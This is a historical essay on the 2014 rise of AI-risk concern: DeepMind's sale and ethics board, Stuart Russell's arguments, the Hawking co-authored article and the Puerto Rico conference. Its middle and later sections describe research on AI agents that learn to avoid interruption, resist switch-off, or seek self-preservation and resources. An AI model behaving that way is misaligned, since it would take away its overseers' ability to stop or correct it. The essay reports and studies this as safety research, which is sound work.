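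The founders also required that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. This condition addressed a different danger from the one in Legg's thesis, because a weapon can do terrible harm while under its owner's full control.

Early reports of the sale made clear that DeepMind had demanded the board. According to Mallaby, Suleyman was the founder most eager to press Google on it. Suleyman later became estranged from Hassabis and was one of Mallaby's sources, so his own telling may have shaped this account. The founders had some bargaining power because Facebook had offered more money than Google. Accounts differ on how badly they needed a buyer. Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash, while Mallaby says it was increasingly constrained by a lack of funds.

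### What became of the conditions

The board achieved little that outsiders could see. Mallaby describes one meeting at Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to which DeepMind had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. Both men listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, which set out to compete with it. Hassabis was furious and felt they had double-crossed him. He had hoped that the best researchers would work together on one project, which he had invited Musk and Hoffman to help oversee.

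In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Hassabis led the combined laboratory, which built Google's flagship Gemini models. Nolan (2026) reported that August, in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Hassabis was giving up the title of chief executive to become chairman.

Despite the bar on military use, the laboratory's parent company took on military work. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements on using AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. Turner, a researcher who tried to stop the deal from the inside, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted Google's AI principles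 hadn't changed. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind because of its military contracts and not because of speculative fears about an AI apocalypse.

The news that DeepMind's founders had asked for conditions on the sale drew public attention, though nobody could have known in January 2014 how well those conditions would hold.

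### The newspapers in January 2014

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the ethics board, and the Huffington Post confirmed it. Bosker (2014) opened the Huffington Post's article of 30 January, *An Ethics Board Could Be Humanity's Salvation*, by announcing that robot overlords were almost certainly coming. Bosker quoted Legg's prediction of eventual human extinction and remarked that it sounded more like a ranting survivalist than an award-winning computer scientist. The opening left out Legg's distinction between extinction within one year and within a million years, which made his answer seem more definite than it was.

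A New York Times blog also linked to the interview on LessWrong, and The Economist covered the story. Kruel asked Legg for a follow-up interview, but Legg replied that DeepMind wasn't talking to the media. Reporters therefore had little information about what the founders feared, apart from an email exchange from 2011.

Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked whether Google was building a robot army or merely improving its search engine, and whether its ethics board was a basic precaution or a last desperate attempt to save humanity. Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, thought a Forbes article with the same title was the best coverage he had seen. In a newsletter, he told MIRI's supporters that Legg was far from the only person at DeepMind who cared about safety, and he recommended Bostrom's forthcoming book, which he had already read three times.

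One machine learning researcher, whom the technology site Re/code did not name, called the board self-aggrandising and said that the field was "a hell of a long way" from needing to worry about the ethics of AI. Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind* quotes Patrick Lin, who directed a group on ethics and emerging sciences at California Polytechnic State University, as saying that such a board should merely raise issues that the designers of AI tools might not consider. This is a much smaller role than the legal control over AGI that Hodson's source later described.

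Stuart Armstrong, a specialist in AI risk, welcomed the board in a broadcast interview, which the Future of Humanity Institute announced on its website. He discussed rapid job losses and mass surveillance as well as the risk of machines escaping human control.

The story brought AI risk to far more readers than LessWrong had, for the unusual reason that people trying to build AGI had demanded protection against it and one of the world's largest companies had agreed. The coverage included very little of the argument, so a reader could learn that Legg feared extinction but not why a machine might cause it. By March, reporters had nothing new to add. Superintelligence would later explain the argument at length.

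*Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers written two years after the sale, still cited it as evidence of concern about AI risk. It begins by asking whether anyone outside science fiction takes the idea seriously, and its answer starts with Google's purchase of DeepMind, the promised ethics board and Legg's fears.

### Concern inside DeepMind and beyond it

Legg told TIME that he talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it posed, partly to see how they reacted, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that her conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. Legg also led the team working on the technical safety of AGI.

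He had much less success with prominent researchers elsewhere. By his own account, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods DeepMind used, both thought his forecast was pretty crazy. They changed their minds only in 2023. DeepMind's reticence can't have helped. Hodson reports that the company took care not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI, and that some of its researchers complained about the layers of approval they needed to publish. The founders could influence people privately, as Hassabis did when he talked to Musk about the danger, but they did not campaign publicly.

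Bostrom gave a talk at DeepMind in September 2014, the month *Superintelligence* came out in America. With Legg as its chief scientist, the company was already familiar with AI risk, though Bostrom may well have persuaded some of its newer employees.

The best-known result of contact between DeepMind and Bostrom's institute is *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by DeepMind's Laurent Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A human operator may need to interrupt such a program to stop it doing harm, but interruptions affect its reward, so it may learn to avoid them.

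Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more reward. But when it rains, the operator switches the robot off outside and carries it indoors. The robot loses reward each time this happens and may learn to stay inside, even on dry days. They called an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

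Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two common methods both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move that estimate toward a target, which combines the reward just received, r, with the estimated value of the next situation, s′:

- Q-learning uses the target r + γ max Q(s′, b), where b ranges over all the actions available next.
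- Sarsa uses the target r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

When an operator forces an agent's next action, the learning algorithm Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, so the interruption distorts what it learns. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best available action, whatever the operator makes the agent do, so it is safely interruptible as long as the agent still gets enough chances to try everything. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change fixes Sarsa by making it learn from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They also extended the result to idealised agents like AIXI, the subject of Legg's thesis.

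The proof shows that an agent can be kept from learning the wrong lesson from past interruptions, but the operator still has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. It also doesn't show how to give the agent a good goal.

DeepMind would probably have done this work even if Bostrom had never published the book. Armstrong had written a technical report in 2010 on making an AI indifferent to whether people change its goals. Orseau had published work in 2011 on ideal agents that can tamper with their own inputs, and had answered Kruel's questions about AI risk. DeepMind was also building powerful reinforcement learning agents, the kind of concrete system that Legg had thought safety research needed. The book may have made it easier to recruit people for such work or to publish it under Google's name, but researchers were already working on the problem, and DeepMind already had a sympathetic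 chief scientist, before the book came out in July 2014.

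## Stuart Russell's case to his fellow AI researchers

AI researchers could dismiss Yudkowsky as a self-taught outsider, and DeepMind's founders mostly kept their worries private. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, was harder to dismiss. He wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, who later ran research at Google. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the book, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Stuart Russell*. Many of the people Russell wanted to persuade had learned AI from it, so they could hardly attribute his worry to ignorance of the subject.

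### From a textbook question to a conviction

The textbook's first edition, dated 1995, ends with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell explained the section in a 2015 Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, saying that people in AI weren't really thinking about the question, probably because success seemed too far off. The section mentions futurists who thought humanity's survival might matter less once it had created higher intelligences, but says only that this is something to think about. The textbook also borrows a joke from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, whose hero confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. Russell was still using the joke on AI researchers about twenty years later, in a set of slides called *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*.

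In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of his colleagues had little interest in the long-term effects of their work. The textbook's third edition, dated 2010, went further than the first. It explained Irving Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and cited both Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and gather resources. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers, that the people who doubted whether superhuman AI would be a good thing were still mostly outsiders in 2010. By 2013 he was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

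The reason Russell gave at the time was progress in AI. The best record of his thinking before *Superintelligence* is *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), interview notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Russell said the case for putting off the question was weaker than it had been five to ten years earlier, because progress had sped up in many areas of AI and a company could now earn billions from a marginal improvement to an algorithm.

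Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, noticed a similar change in his colleagues. A panel of AI researchers that met in 2008 and 2009 saw little urgency and found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. According to Selman in *Intelligence Explosion*, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Selman gives no count, and his five years end at about the time *Superintelligence* came out, but Russell had offered the same explanation before the book was published.

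### What Russell said before July 2014

On 9 August 2013, eleven months before *Superintelligence* was published, Russell chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at the main international AI conference in Beijing. One of the four panellists was Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, as the institute had announced beforehand. Another was Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, remembered an argument about whether humanity ever really faces threats to its existence. Russell wanted AI researchers to organise as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than physicists had over nuclear weapons. Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car, was extremely optimistic.

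The hall was completely full, even though it was a Friday afternoon with no research talks left and the panellists had wondered whether everyone would go sightseeing. Bryson concluded that AI researchers really care about the topic. A full hall is better evidence of curiosity than of concern, and Thrun would have drawn a crowd anyway, but Russell clearly didn't need a bestseller to get his colleagues to attend.

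He gave a public talk on the subject in Dulwich, in south London, that November. By the time of the GiveWell interview in February 2014, he was on CSER's advisory board. He told his two interviewers that researchers avoided the subject partly because most of the people who raised it were science fiction writers or belonged to a fringe without strong technical credentials. He added that experts heard it as an attack on their field and that working on it took time from their own projects. The biggest obstacle, he said, was the lack of a technical framework for studying the problem. That spring he co-signed the article with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek.

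His main idea for a solution probably dates from these months too. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine profile, describes him riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that the purpose of AI should be the quality of human experience, and that a machine serving this purpose would always have to be unsure what people want. Porchlight Books' *About Stuart Russell* dates his professorship in Paris to 2012–2014, so the ride was more likely in early 2014 than in December.

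### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell's best-known statement of the danger came after *Superintelligence*, in a debate that the book had helped to start. On 14 November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014). Lanier described the fear that machines will take over as a kind of religion attached to some useful techniques. He argued that the danger comes from physical devices, such as cheap assassination drones, and that it matters little whether teenagers, terrorists or software control them. Edge's editor, John Brockman, wrote that news reports about Musk and Hawking had prompted the talk. He also partly credited *Superintelligence* with reviving the subject, and he invited replies.

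Russell's reply was called "Of Myths and Moonshine". He thought many of the other contributors were answering bad arguments, such as the idea that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil. He needed to assume only that machines will get better at making decisions. In AI, a good decision is one that can be expected to score highly on a utility function, a rule, normally supplied by the designer, that assigns a value to each outcome. This leads to two problems:

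- The utility function may not quite match human values, which are very hard to pin down.
- Any sufficiently capable machine will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, whatever its task.

Small mistakes in the function can have large effects. If an outcome depends on many variables and the function includes only some of them, a machine maximizing the function will often push the others to extremes, because even a tiny gain in what the function counts outweighs any loss in what it leaves out. For instance, a system designed only to cut a factory's costs has no reason to avoid polluting the river. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

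On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called hopes of getting power from it "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story against experts who were sure that human-level AI was centuries away, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The story is a good reason to distrust such confidence, but it's only one case, and Russell picked it because the expert was wrong. Szilard's idea also took nine years to become a working reactor. Russell acknowledged that none of this proved AI would end the world, but he thought a convincing argument that the possibility was more than tiny was enough reason for concern.

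Russell wanted the field to change its own goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He didn't want governments to regulate basic research. Nuclear fusion researchers treat containment as part of their job, and he thought AI researchers should do the same with value alignment, which means making a system's goals match what people want. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported the comment to its followers in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

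Russell credited "Omohundro, Bostrom, and others" with the more substantial arguments that he felt the other contributors had ignored. The point about self-preservation and resources is Omohundro's, and Bostrom had developed it in his 2012 paper. But Russell left out much of what critics of *Superintelligence* found hardest to believe, such as the assumptions that a machine would improve itself within days or that a single project would outpace the world. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar comparison in a later review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He thought Bostrom's book was openly weird, while Russell argued for a much weaker claim and somehow made the risk sound normal.

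### Teaching machines what people want

Russell already had a technique that might help, called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from a person's behaviour and working out what reward the person is pursuing. Russell proposed it in 1998, long before Bostrom's book, and in 2000 he published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng, who later became one of the best-known sceptics about AI risk.

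He gave Quanta Magazine the example of a household robot that watches its owner get up, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, add hot water and milk, and look happier. The robot should learn that people value coffee in the morning. In another essay for Edge, he explained that it should learn its part in getting people what they value, not start wanting coffee itself. He admitted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and that their values vary. But he thought there was plenty of evidence to learn from, since most of what people have written or filmed is about what they do and how others feel about it. He also thought companies would have to solve part of the problem anyway to sell household robots.

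Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell turned this into a formal model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot both act and receive the same payoff, which depends on a number, θ, that only the person knows. The robot has to infer θ from what the person does.

Their example is about office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot begins by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples:

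- Two staples are the best immediate choice, worth 1.02. But the robot concludes that the person prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92.
- One of each is worth only 1.00. But the robot concludes that the person hardly minds which it makes, and produces 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

When θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, the person does better by giving up 0.02 at the start to teach the robot something. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning would miss the lesson, because the method assumes that people simply do the task as well as they can. A robot designed to account for the fact that the person may be teaching can interpret the lesson correctly.

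The robot's uncertainty might also solve the problem of machines that resist being switched off, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. Russell told the writer Martin Ford, in *Chapter 3. STUART J. RUSSELL*, that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for a sensible owner to allow a good plan or stop a bad one is worth 6 on average.

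Russell told Ford that a machine stops being safe once it is no longer uncertain about what people want, because it then gains nothing by waiting and will eventually stop them from switching it off. It might also be wrong about what they want. Alexander's *Book Review* repeats an example from *Human Compatible* in which a robot learns that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when the true figure is 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot can't learn this if it never considers the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, it can't learn anything general. Russell conceded that nobody had a working system that could handle this.

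In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to pursue this research. Most of the money, about $5.5 million, came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. The Leverhulme Trust and FLI also contributed. More than four months before *Superintelligence* came out, GiveWell was already asking Russell what such research would need, so its interest in him predated the book, though the book may have influenced the size of the grant.

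### How other researchers responded

Most of the sceptics thought the risk too distant to bother with, though few prominent researchers called it impossible. Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very far off, and had warned that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. Yoshua Bengio thought there was quite a bit of time. Russell replied to Ng that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it.

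A 2016 report from AI100, a long-running study of AI's effects based at Stanford, went further, stating that superhuman robots were probably not possible. In *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that he was astonished that AI researchers would defend their field by predicting its failure, and that he suspected they were uniting against what they saw as an attack.

In May 2015 Alexander responded to journalists' frequent contrast between worried celebrities and calm experts by listing distinguished AI researchers who had taken superintelligence or its risks seriously. Russell came first, and others included Shane Legg, his former supervisor Marcus Hutter, Omohundro, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. Alexander chose the names himself, so the list can't show what researchers in general believed. It also includes people who expected superintelligence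 without fearing it, and one of them, Hans Moravec, welcomed the idea that robots would succeed humanity. But it does show that concern within the field was older than *Superintelligence*. Alan Turing and Good are on the list, and Legg and Omohundro had published their warnings by 2008.

Alexander also argued that the two sides barely disagreed about what to do. Both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, and neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research. LeCun, for example, favoured ethics panels and precautions even against an unlikely risk. Alexander thought the two sides mainly disagreed about whether AI might advance so suddenly that the work had to be finished beforehand. He saw little sign that most researchers had understood this possibility.

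Russell's standing helped, but only up to a point. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said on Reddit that Russell's concerns seemed reasonable. But according to *Diary of a Doomer*, an AI researcher's memoir of arguing about AI risk, people in the researcher's part of the field dismissed Russell as "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, because they associated him with methods from before machine learning took over. Journalists preferred to ask LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural networks were producing the breakthroughs, and all three played down the danger.

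According to the memoirist, the mood improved in 2016, partly because of a paper from within machine learning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that June. They asked, for example, how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because its goal covers only dirt, or from closing its eyes so that it sees no mess. Steinhardt had been one of Russell's two interviewers in February 2014.

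"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) cited *Superintelligence* as an example of public discussion about extreme scenarios, but argued that researchers can study accidents without such scenarios and that invoking them can lead to speculation. It also cited work from FHI and MIRI, Russell's research priorities and the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers treated the book as background and wanted some distance from it. That distance made their problems easier for colleagues to accept, but a citation can't show whether they would have chosen the same problems without the book.

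### How independent Russell was

Russell's concern was independent of the book. His textbook had raised the question nearly two decades earlier, and before July 2014 he had also chaired the Beijing panel, joined CSER's board and co-signed the article with Hawking. He later took the paperclip example from the book for Quanta Magazine, and he and Allan Dafoe defended the book in print in 2016. But he had already credited the paperclip argument to Bostrom's work in a conversation with GiveWell in February 2014.

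Russell was only partly independent of Bostrom. He was asking what success in AI would mean before Bostrom had published anything on superintelligence, and inverse reinforcement learning was his own idea. But by early 2014 he was using Bostrom's examples and recommending that GiveWell talk to Bostrom. He wasn't independent of the circle either, because his textbook had cited Yudkowsky by 2010 and he advised an institute that Tallinn had helped found. Still, he was an established scientist who was already asking the question when he came to the circle, so his agreement is better evidence than that of someone the circle had trained.

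Without the book, Russell would probably have made the same case to the same colleagues, but perhaps with much less funding. In February 2014 he recommended starting with a retreat for about a dozen researchers. He expected them to need a few years to publish a framework and some first results, and thought government funding before then was unlikely. Instead, Musk put up $10 million in January 2015, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for a share of it.

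## The Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek article of spring 2014

Russell signed the article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the public mostly noticed Hawking. It was the first project of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was then setting up. The small institute also organised the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where leading AI researchers discussed AI risk with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Elon Musk.

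### How the article came about

Tegmark gives the fullest account in *Life 3.0* (2017), his book about the future of AI. He had worried since his teens that technology was growing faster than people's wisdom in managing it, and for New Year 2014 he resolved not to complain about anything without first thinking seriously about what he could do about it. While touring that January to promote a book about physics, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a non-profit organisation, and they persuaded a fellow physicist, Anthony Aguirre, to join them.

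In London, Tegmark visited DeepMind, which Google had just bought, and came away feeling that its founders might succeed. The next evening, Jaan Tallinn agreed over Skype to donate up to $100,000 a year. The day after that, Tegmark visited the Science Museum and wept as he left, thinking that people might be making themselves obsolete. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, became the fifth founder the following week. Tegmark and his wife called their organisation the Future of Life Institute partly because Bostrom already had a Future of Humanity Institute.

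On 15 March about thirty students, professors and others from around Boston met at Tegmark's house. They agreed that the first big goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream, and Wilczek suggested starting with a newspaper article. Tegmark approached Hawking, whom he knew through physics, and Russell, whom he had never met. The New York Times and many other American papers turned the article down, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, told him she would put it at the top of the front page.

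The film *Transcendence* opened that weekend, with Johnny Depp as an AI researcher whose mind is uploaded to a computer. The Huffington Post version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), begins with the film and warns readers not to let it persuade them that intelligent machines are just science fiction. Wilczek had made his suggestion a month earlier, so the film was a topical opening rather than the reason for the article. The film also shows that, three months before Bostrom's book came out, a Hollywood studio thought superintelligence could draw large audiences.

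### What the four scientists argued

The article is a few hundred words long. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote that AI was advancing quickly, and that driverless cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri were early signs of a race among technology companies. They argued that everything civilisation offers comes from human intelligence, so a much greater intelligence might help end war, disease and poverty.

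Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek discuss the dangers starting with the nearest. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Later, AI might bring both great wealth and great disruption to the economy. In the longer term, they see no fundamental limit to what machines could do, because no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does. Such a machine might repeatedly improve its own design and come to outwit financial markets, scientists and political leaders. They conclude that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can control it.

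The article's most quoted passage compares the arrival of advanced AI to a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in a few decades. Nobody would reply "OK, call us when you get here" and leave the lights on, but Hawking and his colleagues thought the world was treating AI in roughly that way. A few small institutes were doing nearly all the serious research on the problem. The article ends by urging everyone to ask what they could do to improve the odds of a good outcome.

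The comparison assumes that AI will arrive within decades, which many AI researchers doubted. It also makes people look more helpless than they are, because people can influence how AI is designed but could not design the aliens. More importantly, the article never explains why a machine cleverer than people would do something people didn't want. Omohundro and Bostrom had both published an answer in their work on self-preservation and resources. Tegmark offered a simpler one in an essay for Edge after the Puerto Rico conference, saying that people don't generally hate ants, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam and there's an anthill in the way, they will build it anyway. Without such an answer, a sceptical reader of the 2014 article had little reason to be convinced except the standing of the people who signed it.

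### Whose argument it was

Tegmark probably wrote most of the article. In 2013 the website Edge asked what people should worry about, and his answer, *Life As We Know It*, made much of the same case. It contains the point about particles, the references to Irving Good and Vernor Vinge, and nearly the same list of people whom a machine might outwit.

Tegmark's piece was bolder than the Huffington Post article. He argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime would justify spending at least 1% of GDP on studying it. He considered whether people might accept intelligent machines as their heirs, as parents are happy to see a child outdo them, and thought this would depend on whether the machines kept human goals and whether the change came gradually. He also thought the machines would probably be conscious. The Huffington Post article included none of this. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark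 and Wilczek wanted its readers to take the subject seriously and asked for almost nothing specific.

Russell probably contributed the joke about aliens, since he tells a longer version in *Human Compatible*. The closing question about reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks also appeared on his website, though he may have copied it from the article. Scott Alexander quotes the website in his list of concerned scientists, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*.

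The article came out before the book, but Russell and Tegmark may already have read Bostrom's manuscript, as Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI had done three times by early 2014. Both wrote endorsements of the book, which the Future of Humanity Institute posted on its website, and Tegmark's reuses the article's line that AI could be the biggest event in human history and also the last. However, Tegmark's 2013 essay already contained most of the article's argument, so he needed nothing from the manuscript even if he had read it.

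The article may not have been independent of Bostrom. In the book's acknowledgments he thanks Russell and Tegmark, though not Hawking or Wilczek, for extensive discussions that helped clarify his thinking, so at least two of the four had been talking to him about superintelligence while he was writing. Influence could have run in either direction, and Bostrom describes ideas seeping out of the project as well as into it. The acknowledgments are firmer evidence of a connection than the article's mention of his Future of Humanity Institute. The institute exaggerated that mention by announcing that Hawking had cited its work, when the article had only listed it among places where people were studying the problem.

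The article was also not independent of the circle. By Tegmark's account, it was the first project of an organisation that Tallinn was funding, which is a clearer connection than a shared seat on CSER's advisory board. Yet the four were not old allies, and Tegmark had to introduce himself to Russell.

### From the Huffington Post to The Independent

Tegmark believes the article's top spot on the Huffington Post set off a wave of coverage that lasted for the rest of 2014, with Musk, Bill Gates and others joining in. He organised the article, so he isn't a neutral judge, and he gives no evidence that it prompted Musk or Gates to speak up.

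Bloggers picked up the article within days. One quoted the opening on 22 April and remarked that Hawking rarely co-wrote opinion pieces, least of all about a blockbuster. *We should take Skynet seriously*, a post named after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, quoted the passage about the aliens.

News sites seem to have noticed the article mainly after The Independent printed it on 1 May. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* and Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* both reported it as something Hawking and his colleagues had written for the British paper, although the Huffington Post had published it more than a week earlier. The text had hardly changed, though only the Huffington Post version had the aliens send a "text message" and included "scientists, industrialists and generals" in its appeal.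 The biggest difference was the headline, which in The Independent began with Hawking's name. Two reports are a small sample, but they suggest that his name attracted editors more than the argument did.

Those editors also misunderstood Hawking's part in the article. TechRadar was certain that the film had got him thinking, but Wilczek had proposed the article and Tegmark had invited Hawking to sign it. The Humanist's *COSMIC QUEST*, which introduced an interview with Tegmark shortly before a speech he gave that June, was more accurate. It credited Tegmark with having "rallied" Hawking and other luminaries. Scientific American claimed that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to an initiative of Tegmark's. Tegmark's invitation shows that this is true of Hawking in the spring of 2014, although Hawking's place on CSER's board suggests that he was already interested. The claim is wrong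 about how Musk started, because Tegmark contacted him only after Musk had begun to warn about AI in public.

The article's lasting effect on newspapers looks small. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for stories mentioning both AI and "existential risk", and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British papers. Nerlich treats the Hawking article as the main event of 2014 in the British coverage, but saw a real rise in the worldwide count only from around 2017. The search undercounts 2014 because it misses stories that reported a scientist's fear of AI without using the phrase "existential risk", which is also absent from Hawking's most famous remark on the subject.

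### What Hawking told the BBC

Hawking made that remark in an interview that the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and Intel had just built him a new system with help from machine learning experts at the British company SwiftKey. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about this system, which uses a basic form of AI. He said that primitive AI had proved very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He added that once people developed full AI, it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate.

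Hawking's interview with Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, was wide-ranging, and he hadn't arranged it to issue a warning. The BBC listed an adult website among the other subjects.

Hawking's sentence on the BBC travelled much further than the article had. It came from one very famous man and was short enough to be a headline, while the article had four signatories, drew on a film and took several paragraphs to make its argument. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, likened the prospect to the *Terminator* films. In The Conversation, a researcher replied with *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, on the grounds that a warning from someone so prominent and credible deserved a quick response. In February 2016 Edge's *Will artificial intelligence spell the end of humanity?*, a notice about a collection of nearly 200 essays on thinking machines, still opened with Hawking's words,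 and judged that few of the essayists were as pessimistic.

Bostrom's book seems not to have influenced what Hawking said. Hawking's new computer system prompted the question, and in his answer he repeated the idea of a machine that keeps improving itself, which he had already put his name to in April. He may well have known the book by December, since two of his co-authors had endorsed it, but he used none of its distinctive arguments, such as why a machine might resist its makers.

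Hawking would very probably have given the same answer without the book, but the book may have had slightly more influence on how his remark was received. By December reporters could set his warning beside Musk's. Gènéthique's *Hawking* (2014), in a French bioethics news service, linked the warning to Musk's comments in October and to the article in May the day after he gave it. If the book made Musk more outspoken that autumn, it contributed indirectly to the size of the headlines in December.

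### The conference in Puerto Rico

Headlines like these were of limited use to FLI, which wanted to win over the people building AI. The actor Alan Alda led a panel at its public launch that May. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) notes that the geneticist George Church, a CSER adviser, spoke there alongside Tallinn. Tegmark and his colleagues spent the rest of the year preparing a conference. They hoped researchers would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects that could begin at once.

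Tegmark expected eminent researchers to be wary of a controversial meeting run by strangers, so he made it hard to refuse. The organisers held it at a beach resort in January, used Tallinn's money to make it free for guests, and gave it the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". They also kept journalists out and forbade guests to reveal who had said what. Tegmark had watched Musk talk about space at MIT for an hour the previous October, and most of the press had reported only a single phrase about summoning a demon. Above all, he recruited Russell as a partner. Through Russell, FLI brought leaders of the field onto the organising committee, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

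Tegmark names 79 people in the caption to the group photograph. Among them are Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI later that year; all three founders of DeepMind; and several economists and legal scholars. Bostrom is there too, and in his book he thanks eighteen of the others, nearly a quarter of the group, for discussions that helped clarify his thinking. Others, such as Nate Soares of MIRI, belonged to his circle in other ways. But FLI most needed established researchers with no obvious tie to that circle, and many of the people in the photograph fit that description.

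Bostrom sat on the panel about superintelligence on 4 January with Yudkowsky, Musk, Shane Legg, Vinge and three others. Few in the wider audience thought superintelligence was about to arrive. In a poll at the conference, the median guess for when AI would reach human level was 2055, and some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Even so, the audience largely agreed that the field needed more safety research. When Russell mentioned the belief that only people ignorant of AI worried about it, the audience laughed loudly.

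### The open letter

The World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015) credits Russell with drafting the open letter that came out of the meeting and signing it first. The letter recommends more research to make increasingly capable AI "robust and beneficial" and says "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Almost everyone at the conference signed, as did researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Tilli, who had helped Bostrom prepare his manuscript and attended the conference, wrote in Slate of signing alongside Hawking, Musk and Martin Rees. By Tegmark's count, more than 8,000 people eventually signed.

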